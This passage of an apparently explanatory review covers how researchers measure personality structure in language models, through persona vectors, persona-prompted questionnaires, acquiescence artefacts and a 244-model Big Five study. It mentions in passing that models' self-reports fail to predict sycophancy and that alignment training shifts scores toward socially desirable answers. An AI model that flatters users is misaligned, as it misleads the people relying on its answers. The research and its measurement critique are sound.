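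For the model's table, they adapted a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". Take the scale from joyful to miserable. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten situations in which a joyful person and a miserable person would act differently. Qwen then responded to each situation in character, following a prompt such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". For each end of the scale it played five characters, three times per situation, which gives 150 responses. GPT-4.1-mini scored every response from 0 to 100, and Geng and colleagues kept those that clearly expressed the intended end. They averaged the activations at the model's 20th layer over the kept responses and subtracted one end's average from the other's:

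$$h_t = \bar a_t^{(B)} - \bar a_t^{(A)}$$

Here $\bar a_t^{(A)}$ and $\bar a_t^{(B)}$ are the average activations for the two ends of trait $t$, each a list of 3,584 numbers. Their difference, $h_t$, is the direction in which the activations change when the model switches from writing as one kind of character to the opposite kind, for example from joyful to miserable. Of the 414 traits, 385 yielded enough usable responses. Correlating each pair of their directions gives a table with the same rows and columns as the human one.

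To check the filter, four people judged a sample of 100 responses without knowing which end of the trait each prompt had asked for. Among the responses the filter kept, their most common verdict matched the intended end 79% of the time and the opposite end 6% of the time. The rest were ambiguous.

### The Mantel correlation

The Mantel correlation measures how closely two such tables agree. It is the ordinary correlation between the values for every pair of traits in one table and the values for the same pairs in the other. Suppose that in human ratings kind and warm correlate at .8, kind and clever at .1, and warm and clever at 0, while the model's values are .6, .2 and .1. The Mantel correlation is .997, even though none of the values match, because it depends only on which pairs are relatively high or low within each table.

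The 385 traits form 73,920 pairs, which are not independent because each trait appears in 384 of them. A standard significance test would therefore be far too lenient. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the trait labels in the model's table 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations clustered around zero with a standard deviation of .0037. The actual correlation was .765, which corresponds to about 59% of the variance.

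Some of that agreement comes from near-synonyms, which any model that knows the words would place together. The researchers therefore grouped traits whose human ratings correlated at .8 or more, positively or negatively, and removed every pair inside a group, about a fifth of the total. Agreement fell to a correlation of .708. This deals with the most obvious overlap in meaning, but words such as "kind" and "forgiving" also overlap without being synonyms. A stricter control would adjust for the similarity of the trait words in an ordinary embedding model, much as Lin adjusted for item wording.

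Agreement also varied by trait. Geng and colleagues correlated each trait's row in one table with its row in the other, and the median correlation was .80. The correlation was .92 for empath–psychopath, .10 for Coke–Pepsi and −.14 for activist–nonpartisan. They say the tables disagree only on traits for which the human ratings contain little reliable signal. That is plausible for Coke–Pepsi but less convincing for activist–nonpartisan and chronically single–serial dater (.03), on which characters do seem to differ.

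### How much the character names contribute

The design is partly circular because human ratings helped to build the model's table. At each end of a scale, Qwen played the five characters that human raters had scored highest or lowest on it. If raters think one villain is both very cruel and very arrogant, the model may play him for both traits. The two directions will then resemble each other partly because both contain whatever the model associates with that villain. The 385 traits had ten places each, filled by only 877 characters, so the average character was used more than four times.

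Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three worked:

| Prompt names | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|
| Character and trait | .775 |
| Character only | .707 |
| Trait only | .635 |

The trait-only correlation of .635 is the better estimate of what the model represents without help from the human ratings. It corresponds to about 40% of the variance, compared with 60% for the full prompt. Some of that gap may not come from the human ratings, since naming a character probably elicits a clearer performance, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The trait-only correlation is still substantial, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near it.

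The 220 traits are also a favourable selection. Prompts that named only the trait gave enough usable responses for 255 of 402 scales. Among the 54 scales with a morally bad end, prompts for that end failed in 18, which Geng and colleagues attribute to training assistants to decline harmful behaviour. When the prompt also named a character, none of the 54 failed.

### Warmth and competence

Principal component analysis of the 385 directions gave two large dimensions. The first explains 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy and precise from vague, so it is roughly intellectual competence. The second explains 22% and separates warm from cold, forgiving from vengeful and cheery from grumpy. No other component reached 10%. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a social and an intellectual axis in people's judgements of how similar trait words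 are, and later psychologists called the pair warmth and competence.

The match does not depend only on the largest dimension. After removing that dimension from every direction, Geng and colleagues still found a Mantel correlation of .614, and they needed 21 components to cover 90% of the variance.

These two axes group the Big Five traits differently from questionnaire data. One axis combines diligence and knowledge, which are part of conscientiousness and the intellectual side of openness. The other combines kindness and cheerfulness, which correspond to agreeableness and parts of extraversion and low neuroticism. In the meta-analytic table, however, conscientiousness correlates more strongly with agreeableness (.43) than with openness (.20). The comparison is rough because openness scales measure more than knowledge, but it suggests that a model could closely match people's impressions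 of characters and match their questionnaire answers less well.

### Reading a character from dialogue

Directions built from role-play might capture only the style of those role-plays. To test this, Geng and colleagues collected quoted lines, at least 300 words each, for 256 characters who had not served as anchors. They fed the lines to Qwen, averaged the activations and correlated the average with each trait direction. They then compared each character's 385 scores with the human ratings. The median correlation was .328. On the 195 traits where the two tables had agreed best, the median was .403, and 93% of characters had a positive correlation. The correlation for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* was .77.

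Although the characters were new to the procedure, Qwen's training data probably included a lot of writing about them, especially those in famous films such as *The Godfather*. The model may recognise famous lines and associate them with what fans write about the speaker. The failures suggest that recognition doesn't fully explain the results. Little John's blunt lines in *Robin Hood* gave a cold, self-interested profile (r = −.51), although human raters consider him a warm companion. A model that relied only on his reputation would have done better. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method measures how a character talks, which in fiction often differs from who the character is.

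The significance test is also a concern because it shuffles the traits but not the characters. If most characters have somewhat similar human profiles, and most dialogue produces somewhat similar activations, nearly every character could show a positive correlation even if the method cannot tell one character from another. Comparing each character's dialogue with a different character's ratings would show whether this is happening.

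### Do ratings reflect the people rated or the raters' beliefs?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what correlations in personality ratings reflect. In 1966 Passini and Norman showed that people who knew very little about those they were rating still reproduced a familiar factor structure. The raters had little chance to learn this structure from the people they rated, so it presumably came from their existing beliefs about which traits go together.

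Shweder and D'Andrade developed this into the systematic distortion hypothesis. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, quote Shweder as saying that people judging personality confuse "what is like what" with what is likely. Someone who remembers that Ann was friendly will also "remember" that she was helpful, because the words are close in meaning. To support the hypothesis, Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies and compared three tables for each, much as a Mantel correlation compares tables. The first table showed which behaviours occurred together when observers recorded them on the spot, the second showed how later ratings from memory correlated, and the third showed how similar the labels were in meaning. The ratings matched word meaning well but recorded behaviour poorly. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people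 differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organised into the traits that ratings suggest.

Block, Weiss and Thorne replied in 1979 that counting behaviours does not adequately measure complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but said this was irrelevant, since they needed a simple record to test memory against. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, then identified a more specific flaw. Observers recording behaviour as it happened usually ticked only the category that fitted best, while raters working from memory scored every category. If an observer can record a remark as advice or as a suggestion but not both, the two categories can hardly correlate, however similar they are.

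Romer and Revelle tested this on eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose which of eight categories best fit each sentence, and the other four scored each sentence on all eight. All the students then rated the men from memory.

| | Ratings and word meaning | Recorded behaviour and word meaning | Recorded behaviour and ratings |
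|---|---|---|---|
| Shweder and D'Andrade's seven studies | .75 | .26 | .25 |
| Romer and Revelle, best category only | .67 | .40 | .45 |
| Romer and Revelle, all categories scored | .63 | .71 | .91 |

With full scoring, the records made on the spot had almost the same structure as the memories, so there was no sign that memory had added anything. The experiment is a fair criticism of the earlier evidence. But it involved only eight people, and it used sentences containing trait adjectives as its examples of behaviour, so word meaning was already in the material. It therefore can't show that ratings track what people actually do.

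Semin and Greenslade found that similarity in meaning matched the correlations between people's judgments much more closely for adjectives than for verbs. They asked 225 students in Mannheim to imagine a typical extravert, a typical introvert or an unspecified person in settings such as a pub or a seminar, and to judge how well adjectives ("lively", "reserved") and verbs ("joke", "criticize") would apply. The match averaged .83 for adjectives and .24 for verbs. Since the students had observed nobody, their answers came entirely from their beliefs about people and from the words.

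Twin studies provide the main evidence that personality ratings reflect more than raters' beliefs. *Sources of structure* (McCrae, Jang and colleagues, 2001) explains that earlier twin research suggested genetic influences on traits have the same structure as the ratings. Such studies depend on how well one twin's scores predict the other's, and on whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal ones. A belief that kind people are diligent could make one twin's answers consistent with each other, but it wouldn't easily make them predict the other twin's. A more recent article, *What Personality Scales Measure*, treats scores as a mixture of real traits and biases shaped by the respondent's implicit personality theory, and recommends adding ratings by people who know the respondent. Human ratings probably mix the two, though the proportions are less clear.

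### From impressions of characters to a model's own dispositions

Fictional characters can't help settle that dispute, because they have no behaviour beyond what their authors wrote, and authors have implicit personality theories too. Geng and colleagues therefore describe their human table as a record of shared impressions. Qwen's match with the table shows that the model has learned how people describe and imagine characters. Qwen, like DeBERTa, wasn't given a questionnaire, so answering habits can't explain the match. The result is weaker evidence against post-training as the explanation, because Geng and colleagues tested an assistant model but no base model.

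The match is not yet evidence about how the model's own dispositions correlate. The human correlations are across 2,000 characters, but the model's are across 3,584 internal numbers, with no set of respondents. If the directions for kind and patient are similar, then writing as a kind character changes the activations in a similar way to writing as a patient one. It does not follow that a model that is kinder by default is also more patient, just as a novelist can write a convincing villain who is cruel and lazy without being either. The failed prompts show this gap, because Qwen expressed the harmful end of a scale when it had a villain to play but often did not when the prompt named only the trait.

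Geng and colleagues expect other models trained on human language to develop the same two axes, but they tested only one model, which has seven billion parameters. They also did not check whether Qwen uses these directions when it generates text. To find out, researchers would have to edit one trait and see how the model's behaviour and activations change along the others.

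## One model answering questionnaires as many different people

Unlike Geng and colleagues, most researchers who study the personality of language models use questionnaires. Persona prompting is the usual way to make one model's answers vary enough to correlate. The researcher collects a few hundred short descriptions of people and puts one at the top of each prompt, followed by an item and the answer options. One prompt that Sühr and colleagues used describes a vegan who works in marketing, does yoga every day and meditates a lot. The model then rates, from 1 to 5, how far it agrees that it is someone who is outgoing and sociable. With 100 descriptions and 60 items, the answers fill a table of 100 rows and 60 columns. The table has the same form as answers from 100 people, so researchers can run the same factor analysis on it.

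Many of these experiments take their descriptions from PersonaChat, a dataset of four- or five-sentence profiles built to make chatbots' small talk more personal. Serapio-García and colleagues used these profiles in 2023 to get varied questionnaire answers from Google's PaLM models, and others copied the method.

The alternative is to vary the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models, at temperatures between 0 and 1, and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK. The main questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six traits. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, so factor analysis was impossible. For GPT-3.5, the expected six-factor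 model implied correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation never settled on a solution. Peereboom and colleagues then repeated the analysis without specifying which items belonged to which factor. The human items mostly grouped as the questionnaire's designers intended. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits.

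A factor that groups items by the direction of their wording suggests acquiescence.

### How a habit of agreeing changes a correlation table

Take an invented questionnaire with two items for extraversion ("I am talkative", "I am quiet") and two for conscientiousness ("I am tidy", "I am careless"). The second item in each pair is reverse-keyed. Suppose the two traits are unrelated, and that each answer is the sum of the respondent's trait level $t$, their readiness to agree $a$, and noise $e$, which contribute 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance. Once the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed answers, the two kinds of item are

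$$x_{\text{ordinary}} = t + a + e, \qquad x_{\text{reverse}} = t - a + e$$

Flipping puts the trait the right way round, but it turns the readiness to agree upside down. The correlations are then:

| | Talkative | Quiet (flipped) | Tidy | Careless (flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1 | .1 | .3 | −.3 |
| Quiet (flipped) | .1 | 1 | −.3 | .3 |
| Tidy | .3 | −.3 | 1 | .1 |
| Careless (flipped) | −.3 | .3 | .1 | 1 |

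"Talkative" now correlates more strongly with the unrelated item "tidy" than with its opposite. The largest dimension of this table has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and separates the two ordinary items from the two reverse-keyed ones. The real traits come second, with eigenvalues of 1.1 each. The first factor would look much like the one in Peereboom and colleagues' GPT data.

None of this is visible in the trait scores. The extraversion score is the average of the two extraversion items, $t + (e_1 + e_2)/2$, because $a$ is added in one item and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. The two trait scores correlate at exactly 0, as they should. Someone who answers 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets an extraversion score of 3, the same as someone who ticks the middle box twice. If neither of the two items on each scale were reverse-keyed, $a$ would stay in the scores, and they would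 correlate at .35 through agreement alone, slightly more than the average correlation between the Big Five traits in people.

Scores can look reasonable even when the answers to individual items make little sense. Peereboom and colleagues also gave the models a 42-item scale of dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty, which in people correlate negatively with honesty-humility (−.33 to −.57). GPT-4's scores also correlated negatively, at about −.23, and a researcher who looked only at scores might have concluded that the questionnaires worked. But GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items had failed basic checks for whether they had any common factor. GPT-3.5's honesty-humility correlated positively with all four dark traits, at .40 or .41. Four nearly identical values suggest that something shifted all the answers within a run together, perhaps the temperature setting.

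Peereboom and colleagues conclude that human-like traits may not exist in these models. Their data can't support a conclusion that strong because, as they acknowledge, a model may be comparable to one person rather than to a population.

Sühr and colleagues measured agreement gaps without personas, treating each model as one respondent, so their findings have a similar limitation. If a model's gap were the same for every persona, it would shift the average answers without changing the correlations. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the tendency to agree comes from training on human feedback, because raters may prefer a model that agrees with them, but they had no base models to check this against.

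### The BFI-2 under 100 personas

Their second experiment did use personas. (The same four researchers published an earlier paper on this question in 2023 with Florian Dorner as first author, so later work sometimes cites Dorner and colleagues.) GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B answered the 60-item BFI-2 under three set-ups, each giving 100 completed questionnaires:

- 100 PersonaChat personas, with every item in a fresh conversation.
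- The same 100 personas, with the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers.
- No persona. The researchers fixed the first answer to one of the five options and let the model answer the other 59 items.

In human data, the BFI-2's items divide almost cleanly into five rotated components, one for each trait's twelve items, and the reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. No model produced these five groups in any set-up. GPT-4 came closest, because its answers partly separated ordinary items from reverse-keyed ones when it had a persona. Without personas the separation was weaker still, and Llama 2's answers formed only two components.

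Sühr and colleagues then measured how well three hypotheses about the items' structure fitted the answers. These are the comparative fit indices (1 is perfect) for personas that answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation:

| | One factor for each trait | Three narrower factors within each trait | All five traits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
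| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |

The first two columns are averages over the five traits. In the first, GPT-4's answers fit as well as people's, but neither fit well. In the second, the hypothesis splits each trait into the facets that the BFI-2 is supposed to measure (sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion), which improves the fit for people and makes it much worse for GPT-4. When the questionnaire's designers added a factor for acquiescence, the human fit became acceptable or nearly so. Estimation with this factor failed every time on the models' answers.

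This is good evidence that the three models did not reproduce the human structure of the BFI-2. But a hundred respondents is few for 60 items, so some of the failed estimations may be due to sample size. The human value in the last column also comes from a different inventory, the 50-item markers. Still, sampling noise doesn't easily explain why including facets improved the fit for people's answers and worsened it for GPT-4's.

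Cronbach's α, the usual reliability check, would not have revealed this. It measures how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another, and researchers usually accept .70 or more. Llama 2 scored .94, higher than people (.87), but had the worst fit of all. Items can correlate because they share a trait, or because the model gives nearly the same answer to everything.

### Traits that overlap too much

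Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, compared personas from 150 PersonaChat profiles with personas based on 1,000 real participants in a British survey run with the BBC. The prompts described the participants mostly by demographics, such as age, sex, occupation, income and number of children. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the Big Five Inventory and eight scales for related traits, such as aggression, as each persona, with one item per prompt. The human comparison group was 123,828 people from the British survey.

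With the PersonaChat profiles, the Big Five correlated much more strongly with each other than they do in people. The demographic personas gave a more ambiguous picture, but their correlations were also too high. Petrov and colleagues also fitted the five-factor model to every set of answers:

| Answers from | GFI (higher is better) | IFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
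| People | .81 | .75 | .06 |
| GPT-3.5, PersonaChat profiles | .62 | .65 | .09 |
| GPT-4, PersonaChat profiles | .52 | .64 | .11 |
| GPT-3.5, demographic personas | .80 | .57 | .06 |
| GPT-4, demographic personas | failed | failed | failed |

There are no values for GPT-4 with demographic personas, probably because the five factors overlapped so much that the estimation failed. With the PersonaChat profiles, items loaded on their intended factors about as strongly for GPT-4 as for people, except for neuroticism, where all but one of GPT-4's loadings were below .40.

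In the fourth row, GPT-3.5 with demographic personas looks nearly identical to people on two of the three indices, but this may be misleading because most of its loadings were below .50. If items barely correlate, almost any factor model reproduces their correlations with small errors and so scores well on these two indices. The IFI is less affected by this, and its value in this row is the lowest in the table.

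Demographic personas probably produced less consistent answers because age, income and occupation reveal little about personality. The model has to guess separately for each item, so its answers to two extraversion items may not agree. Only three or four of the thirteen scales reached an α of .70 with these personas. With PersonaChat profiles, all thirteen did for GPT-4 and eleven for GPT-3.5.

### Five clear components from 2,000 invented people

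De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) reported almost the opposite result in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They asked GPT-4 to invent 2,000 people and describe each in three short phrases. One was a 32-year-old software engineer, described as a "quiet person who loves puzzles" and as always eager to learn. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, then filled in the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory, for each person. Each prompt contained all ten items in random order, and they averaged the answers over ten repetitions.

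The analysis produced five components, one for each trait. Every item loaded between .84 and .97 in absolute value on its own trait's component, with the expected sign, and no loading on any other component exceeded .21. This is closer to perfect simple structure than people's questionnaire answers usually come.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and the inventory probably matters most. The BFI-10 has two items for each trait, one of them reverse-keyed, and some pairs are close to antonyms, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". A model can therefore produce five components just by recognizing five pairs of opposites. The BFI-2 has twelve items per trait, covering three facets, so a model also has to represent, for example, that assertive people tend to be energetic.

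Who wrote the personas also matters. One version of GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and another rated them, so both presumably associate similar traits with, for example, a software engineer. GPT-4's descriptions also include many character traits ("creative and innovative"), while PersonaChat profiles focus more on facts and hobbies. Explicit Big Five terms were rare, with "extroverted" in only 8 of the 2,000 descriptions. When de Winter and colleagues asked for personas in Big Five terms, the average main loading rose from .92 to .94. Personas modeled on film characters gave .95, and two sets of "realistic" personas gave .90 and .89. Big Five terms therefore strengthened a structure that was already clear when such terms were rare.

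Averaging over ten runs, the larger sample and the newer model would also help. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The components were clear, but the correlations between them were often unlike those in people. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −.26, against .21 in the meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues. (The .21 is apparently uncorrected for measurement error; the corrected value is .29.) Neuroticism and openness correlated at .29, against −.12 in people. When neuroticism is reversed, the ten correlations average .03, while the corrected human ones average .31. Still, the persona correlations and the corrected human ones correlate at about .64 across the ten pairs, so GPT-4 put the pairs in roughly the right order but missed the general tendency of favorable traits to go together.

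One reason may be that GPT-4 made almost all of its personas conscientious. They averaged 9.7 out of 10 on the trait, so its correlations depend on small differences between them. The negative correlation with extraversion could reflect a stereotype of quiet people as meticulous professionals and outgoing people as slightly less meticulous. De Winter and colleagues raise the possibility that the persona correlations are purer than the human ones because people's answers contain response biases. That would explain correlations closer to zero, but it is a less natural explanation for the several that have the opposite sign.

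### Personas built from real people

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly replaces invented profiles with information about actual people, so simulated scores can be compared directly with real ones. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 357 people with 32 questions designed to bring out personality, such as one about a moment when art inspired them. They put each transcript into a prompt and had seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, answer the BFI-2 as that person. The simulated trait scores correlated with the interviewees' own at .43 to .52 on average, depending on the model. Doctoral students who read transcripts from an earlier field test reached .36.

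Wang and colleagues also compared the loadings with those from a separate sample of 1,559 people. When the models worked from interviews, Tucker's φ for the three facets of extraversion was at least .92 in most cases. Llama 3 8B's values were negative for some facets when it worked from PersonaChat profiles or lists of trait adjectives, but .98 or higher when it worked from interviews. With PersonaChat profiles and adjectives, correlations between facets also sometimes exceeded 1, as they had for GPT-3.5 in Peereboom and colleagues' analysis.

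These results are much better than those from 2023 and 2024, but the test is easier. The researchers specified in advance which four items belonged to each facet, and four loadings with the same sign will usually have a high φ. For the five-factor model, they used facet scores instead of single items. Each BFI-2 facet score averages two ordinary and two reverse-keyed items, so any uniform habit of agreeing cancels out before the analysis starts. The newer models may well have less of this habit, but the five-factor fit can't show whether they do.

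Apart from openness, the simulated interviewees' traits mostly correlated with helpful and harmful behavior at work in the same direction as in people, but often more strongly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on typical or idealized associations, whereas real people vary in ways that weaken them.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* gives the most precise estimate of this exaggeration. The researchers gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five items. The models then answered as each participant on nine more questionnaires, which covered topics such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The correlations in the models' answers closely tracked those in the participants' real answers. The researchers regressed the models' correlations on the human ones, where a slope of 1 would mean that the models got the strength right on average. Every model's slope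 was above 1. Gemini 2.5's was 1.42, so a human correlation of .30 becomes roughly .43. Shuffling the order of the Big Five items or asking each question to be predicted separately hardly changed Gemini's slope.

The researchers' explanation is that inattention and passing moods add random error to human answers, which weakens correlations, and that the models filter this error out. The models' answers were more consistent within scales (an average α of .87, against .75 for people). Dropping participants who had rushed strengthened the human correlations by a factor of 1.08, and adding random noise to a model's predictions lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12.

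Higher reliability can only be part of the explanation. Random error multiplies a correlation by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scales' reliabilities, so raising both from .75 to .87 strengthens correlations by a factor of .87/.75, or about 1.16. The slope among the nine predicted scales, leaving out the Big Five, was 1.41. Even perfectly reliable scales would give only 1.33 by this calculation, although α misses some kinds of error, such as a bad mood that lasts through the whole session.

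The rest probably comes from the design. Suppose that in people, stress correlates with neuroticism at .5, self-compassion correlates with it at −.5, and the two have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at −.25. A model that predicts both from neuroticism alone will make them correlate at −1, because it has no information about anything else that affects either one. The real models had 20 answers to work with, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction. Adding noise to the predictions would reduce the slope under either explanation, so the noise experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

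Models exaggerate the correlations between traits, at least when they extrapolate from real people's Big Five scores. Among people GPT-4 invented, the correlations were mostly too weak or had the wrong sign. The correlations a persona study finds therefore depend heavily on which personas it uses.

### What varies in a persona study

De Winter and colleagues' results with one model and five sets of personas support the same conclusion. The realistic sets produced correlations similar to the original ones, but the correlations were noticeably different for film characters and for personas described in Big Five terms. If the correlations came from the model itself, changing the people it imitated shouldn't have changed them much.

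There is also an algebraic reason. Write a model's score on trait $A$ under persona $p$ as $m_A + d_{A,p}$, where $m_A$ is the model's level of the trait when it has no persona and $d_{A,p}$ is the change that the persona causes. Because $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the same for every persona,

$$\operatorname{cov}_p(m_A + d_{A,p},\; m_B + d_{B,p}) = \operatorname{cov}_p(d_{A,p},\; d_{B,p})$$

The model's defaults $m_A$ and $m_B$ can contribute to a correlation only when the respondents are different models. When one model plays every respondent, a kind model and a spiteful one would give the same table if they portrayed other people in the same way, except near the ends of the 1-to-5 scale. The table reflects how the model represents differences between people, and the 2025 results support the text explanation for this.

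## Big Five answers from 244 language models

In July 2026, Zierahn and colleagues reported giving a Big Five test to 244 different models from 49 families, so differences in the models' default character could affect the correlations. They asked whether Big Five inventories suit language models, whether the scores distinguish one model from another, and whether the answers have the human five-factor structure.

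### Items that apply to a model

A questionnaire has content validity when its items are relevant to the trait, cover it adequately and make sense to the respondents. Psychologists usually check this before analysing answers, because correlations between irrelevant items are hard to interpret.

Many personality items written for people fail for obvious reasons when given to models. "I leave my belongings around" is a sign of low conscientiousness in a person, but a model has no belongings, so its answer can't describe its behavior. Zierahn and colleagues had used this item and "I am the life of the party" as examples in their March 2026 position paper. They also noted that models often refuse to answer personality items.

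For the July study, Zierahn and colleagues assessed five inventories and gave the best one to all 244 models. Items in their original human wording did not reach sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could. An adapted item measures the same trait but replaces a situation that only a person can be in. In an invented example, "I leave my belongings around" might become "I leave long answers disorganised".

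Once the items are adapted, human loadings for the original wording are no longer an exact benchmark, so some of the difference between models and people may come from the rewriting. But if adapted items still don't produce five factors, questions about parties and untidy rooms are a less likely explanation.

### What a 3% share means

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so someone who saw a single score could hardly guess which model it came from. For example, if model A scores 3, 4, 4 and 5 on four occasions and model B scores 3, 4, 5 and 5, their averages are 4 and 4.25. The squared deviations of all eight scores from the overall mean add up to 4.875, and the gap between the two averages contributes 0.125 of that, or 2.6%.

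How much this damages the correlations depends on where the other 97% comes from. Some of it could be harmless. If every model scores high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, the gap between the two traits adds to the total variance without making the models any harder to tell apart. Random variation is worse, but it shrinks when researchers average many answers. If 3% of the variance in single answers came from the model and the rest were independent noise, an average of $k$ answers would have a reliability of

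$$\frac{.03k}{.03k + .97}$$

This gives .24 for ten answers, .65 for 60 and .90 for 300. So even with a small share of the variance, each model could have a stable profile, as long as the test is long enough. But if the 3% applies to finished trait scores, the answers have already been averaged, and the scores are nearly useless for comparing models.

Small differences between respondents also make correlations unstable. Here are four invented models that answered ten items for each of two traits:

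| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Model 2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Model 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The correlation is 0. If model 1 answers a single agreeableness item with 5 instead of 4, that raises its score to 4.3 and the correlation to .58. If the respondents were instead four people, with scores of 2.5 in place of 4.2 and 4.5 in place of 4.3, the same one-point change would raise the correlation from 0 to only .03.

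A pool of 244 models reduces this problem, but less than 244 unrelated models would, because the average family has about five members, which probably share training data and methods. If models in the same family correlated at .5, the pool would carry about as much information as 82 unrelated models. A trait correlation of .30 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about .09 to .49, compared with .18 to .41 for 244 independent models. Most studies test far fewer models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which compares models across many questionnaires, warns that estimates within one questionnaire can be unstable when few models complete it.

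### Four traits that behave as one

The answers did not recover the five-factor structure. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or higher. A correlation of .92 means that one trait accounts for about 85% of the variance in another, compared with 18% for the largest correlation in people. The four traits therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, and the inventory distinguishes at most two dimensions instead of five.

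The Big Five traits also overlapped too much when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered as PersonaChat characters. The short character profiles could explain that overlap, but not the overlap here, because these models had no characters to play.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Alignment training systematically shifted the scores toward socially desirable traits. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated models, because the two versions share an architecture and pretraining text.

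If every model's trait scores shifted equally, the correlations between traits would stay the same. They would change if some models shifted more than others, or if some did not shift at all. Desirability could produce the collapse through such uneven shifts, since it would raise scores on several favourable traits together.

### The conclusion that models lack a human-like personality

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that language models' Big Five scores do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality. They add that applying human frameworks to models produces misleading descriptions, which people then use to benchmark, compare and govern them. They call for evaluation methods developed for models.

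The position paper had reached the same conclusion from published research. It found that models fully meet none of six defining features of personality, which require a trait to be internal to the individual, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behaviour, and a good summary of that behaviour.

"Not fully met" covers both features on which models fall short and features on which the evidence is unsettled. Models are clearly not consistent enough across situations, since their scores change with the wording of the prompt, an assigned personality and the conversational partner. There is too little research on stability over time to say much. Some studies found similar scores in repeated tests, but others found limited stability. Research on behaviour is also mixed. Personalities assigned by prompt affect what models write, but models' self-reports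 often fail to predict behaviour such as sycophancy.

Zierahn and colleagues expected models to share one socially desirable profile, partly because developers use similar safety constraints and instructions. The 3% share found four months later is consistent with this. It is good evidence against using the inventory to rank models, but much weaker evidence that a given model has no dispositions. If every nurse on a ward were equally patient, a patience questionnaire would not distinguish between them, even though they were all patient.

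### Are the models simply too alike?

Perhaps models have a human-like trait structure but are too similar to one another for it to show. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) offers some support for this similarity. It compared models with people on the 50-item Big Five Markers. The models' scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness were generally higher and more concentrated than people's. Extraversion scores overlapped most with the human distribution.

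Psychologists know this problem as restriction of range. Suppose a sample contains only people with similar levels of agreeableness, so that its standard deviation on the trait is a fraction $u$ of the population's. A population correlation $r$ between agreeableness and another trait then becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $u$ at one third, the human correlation of .43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness falls to about .16, and measurement error would weaken it further. So if the only difference from humans were that the models are too alike, their trait correlations should be weak and erratic. That would explain why five factors did not appear, but not why four traits correlate at .92 or more.

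Confirmatory factor analysis corrects the correlations between factors for measurement error, in effect dividing them by the reliability, so low reliability magnifies chance variation. If two traits truly correlated at .43 and each had a reliability of .2, the observed correlation would be about .09, with a standard error of about .06 for 244 independent models. After correction, the estimate would be .43 with a standard error of about .32. One pair of traits could plausibly reach .92 by chance. It is much less likely that all six pairs among four traits would do so, although the six estimates are not independent.

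A modified version of the alternative fits better. The models could be too alike in what separates one trait from another while still differing in something that moves all four. If each trait score is the sum of a part shared by all four traits and a part specific to that trait, a correlation of .92 means that the shared part has 11.5 times the variance of the specific part. In people, the average correlation of .31 corresponds to a ratio of about .45. The specific variance in models would therefore have to be about 1/26 as large, relative to the shared variance, as it is in people. The Big Five structure might then reappear in a more varied pool of models, but the shared part would still need an explanation.

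### Models differ in how they use the scale

One possible source of the shared part is a habitual way of answering. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people. The inventory was close to balanced, with 40% to 60% of the items for each trait reverse-keyed.

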